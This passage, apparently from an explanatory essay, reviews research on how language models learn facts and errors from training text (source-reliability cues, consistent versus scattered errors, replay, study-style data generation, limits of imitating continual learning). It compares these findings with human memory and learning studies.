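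Both versions also included four writers whose equations used only three of the operators. Joshi and colleagues then asked the model to continue each writer's equations with the fourth operator. In the version with generally truthful writers, the model gave true answers for a writer who had been right so far and false answers for a writer who had been wrong. In the other version, the text included the right answer for every operator, but nothing linked the right answers to each other. The model's answers there followed no clear pattern, and it gave false answers even for the most truthful writer.

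In the same experiment, the model continued a false writer's errors as readily as a truthful writer's correct answers. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from its activations, whichever writer it was imitating. The persona hypothesis therefore explains how a model might separate truth from falsehood, but the context or later training still has to determine which one it outputs. Real text also rarely labels its writers so clearly, and the features that truthful writers share may be superficial.

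*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models follow what is true or what sounds true. The prompts contained claims that were easy to judge, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During training, models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, so more training did not steadily make them better at telling the two apart.

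### Learning which sources to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record affects how much a model learns from it later. They gave famous people made-up names and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about these people, along with statements of who each name stood for. Each statement began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other always contradicted them.

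The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, without any questions. When they tested it, the model was more likely to answer as though a statement was true if that statement carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, and the training loss was almost the same for both tags. The effect was small but statistically clear, and stronger in larger models.

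One result doesn't fit the pattern, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain it. When asked directly who a name stood for, the model did better on names introduced with a completely new tag than on names introduced with the reliable one. The researchers also note that they used only toy data.

Models seem to have picked up similar preferences from ordinary text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people, with each version in a different style. A model with no preference would favor each version in 50% of tests. Llama 2 preferred facts in newspaper style to those in novel style in 63.9% of tests, and to those in social media style in 60.7%. It preferred facts from well-spelled biographies to those from badly spelled ones in 59.5%.

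The researchers propose that models favor kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added biographies that each supported either the newspaper or the novel version. When the added biographies were split evenly, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine in ten agreed with the novels, the model came to favor novels, even for people the added biographies didn't cover. A model can therefore learn to favor a source because it agrees with most of the other text, whether or not that text is right.

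By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that apparent credibility made little difference when they trained models on documents supporting a false claim. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the models believed the claim equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat. Whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly mattered more. Even a notice at the top of each document saying it was meant to make models believe something false reduced belief only in the most blatant falsehoods.

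The two results may be compatible. In the experiment with biographies, the same training run included two conflicting versions, so a small preference could decide which one prevailed. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, which conflicted only with what the model had learned before. When tens of thousands of documents agree, the credibility of each may not matter much.

Credibility influences models more when the conflict is in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models then consistently favoured the more credible source, even when they could decline to choose. A model that favours the more credible of two articles in its prompt may not have given credible sources the same preference during training.

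### Scattered errors and shared ones

In most of these experiments, models favor the truth over errors that differ from each other, but they learn errors that are consistent. In Krestnikov's other results, when the text contained four random wrong solutions for every right one, a model that copied the frequencies would have had a corrected share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model reached 36%. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the model preferred whichever kind of solution was more common. It preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

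The same thing happened with ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46–49% of comparisons.

Errors can be learnable even when they vary. In another experiment, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers. When the text used one of these at random, the right answer's corrected share was 54–57%. When one digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the share fell to 43–45%. The right answer was still ahead of that wrong answer, so the models hadn't simply adopted the false system. They may just have learned the arithmetic less well.

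This pattern has exceptions. A model still reproduces scattered errors when it samples at an ordinary temperature, as the chess and invented-fact experiments show. The truth can win over a shared error if the people who know better write more about the subject, or if the text carries signs of an unreliable source. In the experiment with stored tables, the one-entry version was a consistent false rule, yet the right solution had a corrected share of 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest. That rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no explanation for why it did worse than the other false rules.

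## Do people learn facts differently?

People favour sources that agree with most of what they have read and heard elsewhere, as a model does when it favours newspapers because they agree with most of its other training text. They learn most of their facts from what others say and write, and they repeat many mistakes. Psychologists have studied how people memorise facts, whom they copy and how tests affect memory, and each of these has a rough counterpart in model training.

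### A fast memory and a slow one

People remember more when they spread their practice over time than when they cram it into one session. *Prior episodic learning and the efficacy of retrieval practice* lists this as an established finding, along with the benefit of mixing topics instead of practising them one at a time. Chang and colleagues' experiments don't show whether spacing also helps models, because the gap between exposures was always the same. Mixing clearly matters for models, though, and is central to an influential theory of human memory.

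James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems in 1995. It starts from a weakness of artificial neural networks, which *A complementary systems account of word learning* describes. A network that learns through small changes to its weights can generalise to new cases, but it can take in a new association only slowly, over many presentations, and only if training mixes that association with old ones. If training switches abruptly to new material, the new associations can wipe out the old, which researchers call catastrophic interference.

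According to the theory, the brain avoids the problem by having two systems:

- The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, learns quickly. It stores even similar experiences as distinct patterns, so they don't interfere.
- The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly. It stores similar experiences as overlapping patterns, which lets it generalise.

The fast system then trains the slow one offline, for example during sleep, when the hippocampus presents new experiences mixed with others, according to the summary in *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation*. Recordings from animals fit this account. Some hippocampal cells fire when an animal is in a particular place, and *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes how the same patterns recur faster when the animal rests. The recordings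 show that this replay happens but don't yet prove that it trains the neocortex. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* notes that the neocortex can also learn quickly when a new memory fits what a person already knows.

A language model resembles the slow system. Overlapping patterns would explain why Kaplan and colleagues' invented Greek city also shifted a model's answer for Milan towards Greece. The prompt is loosely like the fast system, because a model can use a fact from its prompt after one reading, but nothing normally transfers that fact to the weights. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a person can explain something to a model in one conversation and find no trace of it in the next.

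Developers who want to add facts to the weights have to train the model further, and they often mix in some of the old training text to limit forgetting, which is also called replay. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) analysed why replay works, using a simplified transformer with one layer. The analysis found that methods which restrain changes to the weights affect only how fast the model forgets, whereas replay changes where it ends up.

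Suppose that people called John mostly study mathematics in the old text and always study law in the new text. Training on the new text alone pushes the probability of "mathematics" after "John" towards zero, whether the model learns quickly or slowly. If a tenth of the training examples are old ones about a John who studies mathematics, the loss is lowest when that probability is 10%. The surname can then show which John the text is about.

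Wang and colleagues found that in larger models, even a small share of old text greatly reduced forgetting. They also had the old model write the replay text, prompting it with influential snippets of the new material. This is closer to what the hippocampus supposedly does than keeping an archive is. Their negative result about restraining the weights may not apply to every such method, since Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the damage without any replay by penalizing changes to the model's output.

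Models also need far more text than people do. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 3.5 billion words in 80 years. At three-quarters of a word per token, reading the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 3,000 such lifetimes. This comparison overstates the difference a little, because a model learns facts about far more subjects than any person does, and people also learn from what they see, hear and do. But a model needs many exposures to learn even a single fact, while a person can often remember a surprising one after hearing it once.

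### Whom people copy

Children sometimes copy even the useless parts of what they are shown. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-old children and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. When the box was transparent, making it visible that this step was useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped it but the children still copied it.

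Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil reported in 2007 that children kept copying useless steps under time pressure and even after a direct warning. They proposed that children treat whatever an adult does to an object on purpose as a necessary part of how it works. This helps children learn about devices whose workings are hidden, but it also turns an adult's pointless habits into a child's false beliefs about cause and effect. Next-token training similarly lets a model learn from what people write, but the model can learn their mistakes too.

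Children are more selective about whom they believe. Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris (2005) had preschoolers watch two people name familiar objects. One was always right, while the other made obvious mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds tended to ask the accurate person and accept that person's answer, but three-year-olds did not. Both age groups preferred someone who seemed to know the names to someone who admitted not knowing them.

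Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a weak version of this in a language model, which learned more from statements carrying a tag that had been reliable before. The children could see the ball, but they had learned from other people that it is called a ball, so they were checking one speaker against what many others had said. The model similarly learned which tag was reliable from how well the tagged statements matched the rest of its training text. But it needed a training run to learn this, while the children needed only a handful of examples.

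Relying on testimony does not in itself set models apart from people, because adults rely on it too. People know even their own birthdays only because someone told them. Owain Evans gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which many people can state, though few have gone through the proof. Evans thinks this is more common for models because they recall many more facts than any one person. He also thinks models may be less aware of what evidence they have for a claim.

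People can check some of what they hear, though, especially about things close at hand. They can walk past a shop to see whether it has closed, but few could check Fermat's Last Theorem. Most people's knowledge of history or medicine is no better checked than a base model's.

### What a test does to memory

People also learn by being tested, even if nobody marks the test. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 students study short passages about the sun and sea otters. The students then either studied a passage again or wrote down everything they could remember of it, without being told what they had missed. Five minutes later, students recalled 81% of a passage if they had restudied it and 75% if they had been tested on it. After a week, the figures were 42% for restudying and 56% for testing.

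In a second experiment, 180 other students had four periods for a single passage, divided between studying and testing. They also rated how well they expected to remember it in a week, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Times read | Expected memory | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studied four times | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Studied three times, tested once | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
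| Studied once, tested three times | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who read the passage most often were the most confident but remembered the least after a week. The benefit of testing can't come from seeing the material again, because students taking a test saw only what they could recall, about 70% of the passage in the group tested three times. The five-point difference after a week between students tested once and those tested three times could easily be due to chance.

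Later work supports the main result. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* (2024) puts the benefit at between 0.50 and 0.63 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Practising recall can beat restudying even in the short term. In an experiment from *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, people who practised recall answered 57% of questions correctly after five minutes, compared with 31% for those who reread the material, and they still scored higher a week later.

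A language model gets no such benefit from answering a question, because answering leaves its weights unchanged. Training it on its own unmarked answers wouldn't help much either. Take the model that gives X a probability of 70% and Y 30%, and let z be the number that softmax turns into the probability of X. Training on the answer X pushes z up in proportion to 0.3, and training on Y pushes it down in proportion to 0.7. The model produces X 70% of the time, so the average push is

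0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The same cancellation holds for every weight in a network that samples its answers from its own probabilities. Always training on the model's most likely answer would change the weights, but it would make the model more confident whether or not that answer was right. To learn from a test, a model therefore needs outside information, such as an answer key, the original document or, in reinforcement learning, a score.

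### Study methods for models

Several researchers have also borrowed from human study habits by changing what the model reads. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama 2 on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until it could predict the text almost perfectly. The 7-billion-parameter version still answered only 27.6% of questions about the films correctly. The usual next step, training on questions about other films, raised this to 30.3%.

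They then trained the model on questions about one set of films, next on those questions together with the matching articles, and finally on the new articles. This raised accuracy to 48.1%. A similar method raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.4% to 62.7%. The order mattered even when the material was the same. Accuracy was 38.2% when each question came up several times in a row before its article, compared with 27.2% when the articles came first. When the researchers spread the repetitions out, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points.

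Jiang and colleagues think the questions teach the model how people will later ask for a fact, which helps it store the fact in a form it can retrieve. For example, the article on *Oppenheimer* contains the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", which doesn't repeat the film's name, so a model can learn to predict the sentence without linking Lame to the film. Their explanation fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that mixing questions into the original training helped the model use the facts in their biographies. But the model always saw the right answers, so this training is more like looking at old exam papers before starting the textbook than like taking a test.

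A model can also choose how to study. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, asked a model to suggest ways to study each document, such as drawing up a timeline, making analogies or quizzing itself, and then to apply them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting text. For comparison, they trained it on other versions of the same documents, and they tested it on obscure facts from Wikipedia and on facts from companies' financial reports:

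| Training text | Wikipedia facts | Financial facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 7% | 4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 44% |
| Active reading, general | 63% | 66% |
| Active reading, aimed at the type of test | 66% | 61% |

On the Wikipedia facts, the model did as well from memory as the base model did with the right document in its prompt, probably because its training text was varied. The generated questions covered slightly more of the tested answers than active reading did, but they were much more similar to one another. A stronger teacher doesn't explain the gain, since notes written by a 70-billion-parameter model worked no better than the smaller model's own.

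The method still uses far more text than people need. Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words for 3,449 Wikipedia questions, or more than a million per question. Roediger and Karpicke's students recalled about 70% of a passage of about 260 words after reading it three or four times. The tests are too different to compare the scores directly, and each Wikipedia article contains many facts besides the one in the question, but these differences don't fully explain such a large gap.

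Replay helped the model learn new facts as well as keep old ones. When Lin and colleagues added more Wikipedia articles to the training text, the model got worse at the original questions. For example, when asked who won a certain award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. They then raised the learning rate and mixed in a large amount of ordinary web text. For reasons they don't know, accuracy recovered, even though the model trained on the original articles for no more steps than before.

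Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested whether variety in ideas matters more than variety in wording. They collected 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports, and had models rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook section and a set of questions and answers. Every training run contained the same number of tokens about the documents. In the run that most closely matched ordinary next-token training, OLMo 2 7B got these scores on multiple-choice questions:

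| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that combine facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The rewritten versions helped modestly, even though they contained the tested phrases less often than the original did. The model trained only on rewritten versions learned the facts better than the model trained only on the original, answering more questions correctly even though it gave the original's exact words a lower probability. Models with 1 billion parameters gained little, and the advantage grew with model size.

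Lee and colleagues also found that a model learned more from a document when they added text about the background knowledge the document assumed. This resembles how the neocortex learns things faster when they fit what a person already knows. However, the added text did not help more consistently than an equal amount of paraphrase.

### Can a model copy a way of learning?

In all of these experiments, researchers decided when the model would learn and ran the training, whereas people learn continually without anyone arranging it. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model can't pick up this ability by imitation, even though the people who wrote its training text were learning.

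Byrnes, who works on AI safety, gives the example of a program that learns the video game *Breakout* by trial and error. Each time it plays, a fixed rule changes its weights, and over a million steps it goes from random moves to expert play. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the next move from a record of all those moves, and its developers then freeze its weights. It may play as well as the program did at any stage in the record. Byrnes expects it won't discover better strategies than those recorded, though the original program might if it kept running.

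The reason is that the record shows the results of millions of weight changes, while the transformer's weights are now fixed. To continue the learning, it would have to use its activations to simulate all the later weight changes. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find the learning rule and run it, but Byrnes thinks no real transformer could do this. The only practical way to find out what a learning process does after millions of steps is to run it, and anyone who does that is no longer relying on imitation. Similarly, a model might imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between.

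Some readers replied that a model can write notes to itself. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a long series of notes allows many more steps of reasoning than the network has layers. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, which nobody in the discussion had actually run. Imagine that developers remove every trace of linear algebra from a model's training text, then put a textbook on it in the prompt. The later chapters make no sense without the earlier ones, and the model has to interpret all of them afresh, within its fixed number of layers, for each token it writes. On this view, the model's notes only add to the text it has to interpret in this way. One reader countered that a model could learn, through reinforcement learning, to write explanations that its early layers can process quickly.

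A different reply accepts the limit but denies that imitation causes it. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out only about that many learning steps in one pass, however it was trained. A network with a large internal state that it keeps updating, such as a recurrent network, might do better. One reader gave a small example of a recurrent network that had learned to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines. It trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning successfully up to step 100. That is far short of millions of steps, but it suggests that imitation can sometimes reproduce a way of learning.

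Others proposed turning what a model has read in its prompt into changes to its weights, either by further training or with a second network that predicts the changes. Byrnes doesn't rule out that something like this could work, but says the learning would then come from the code that updates the weights.

Byrnes makes a good case that a transformer with frozen weights can't imitate years of human learning, but his argument depends more on the frozen weights and the fixed number of layers than on imitation. It also applies more to new concepts than to single facts, since a model can immediately use a birthday or an address from its prompt. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture doesn't settle whether he is right, because the model may have needed only concepts already in its training text.

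### Differences of degree and of kind

People and models differ mostly in degree. Both rely on testimony, copy errors along with facts, and can learn which sources to trust. Models need vastly more text than people do, which may reflect a different way of learning, but researchers have not yet agreed on the cause.

People and models seem to differ in kind in two ways. First, people's memories change as they use them. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, for example, students remembered more after taking an unmarked test. A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again, but that is how developers run models today, and methods such as replay could make more frequent training practical. Second, people can check some claims by looking or by trying things out. Next-token training includes no such checking, although reinforcement learning with checked answers supplies part of it.

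The second difference matters more for truthfulness. A model that updated its weights every night from the day's news would know about recent events, but would also learn whatever the news got wrong.
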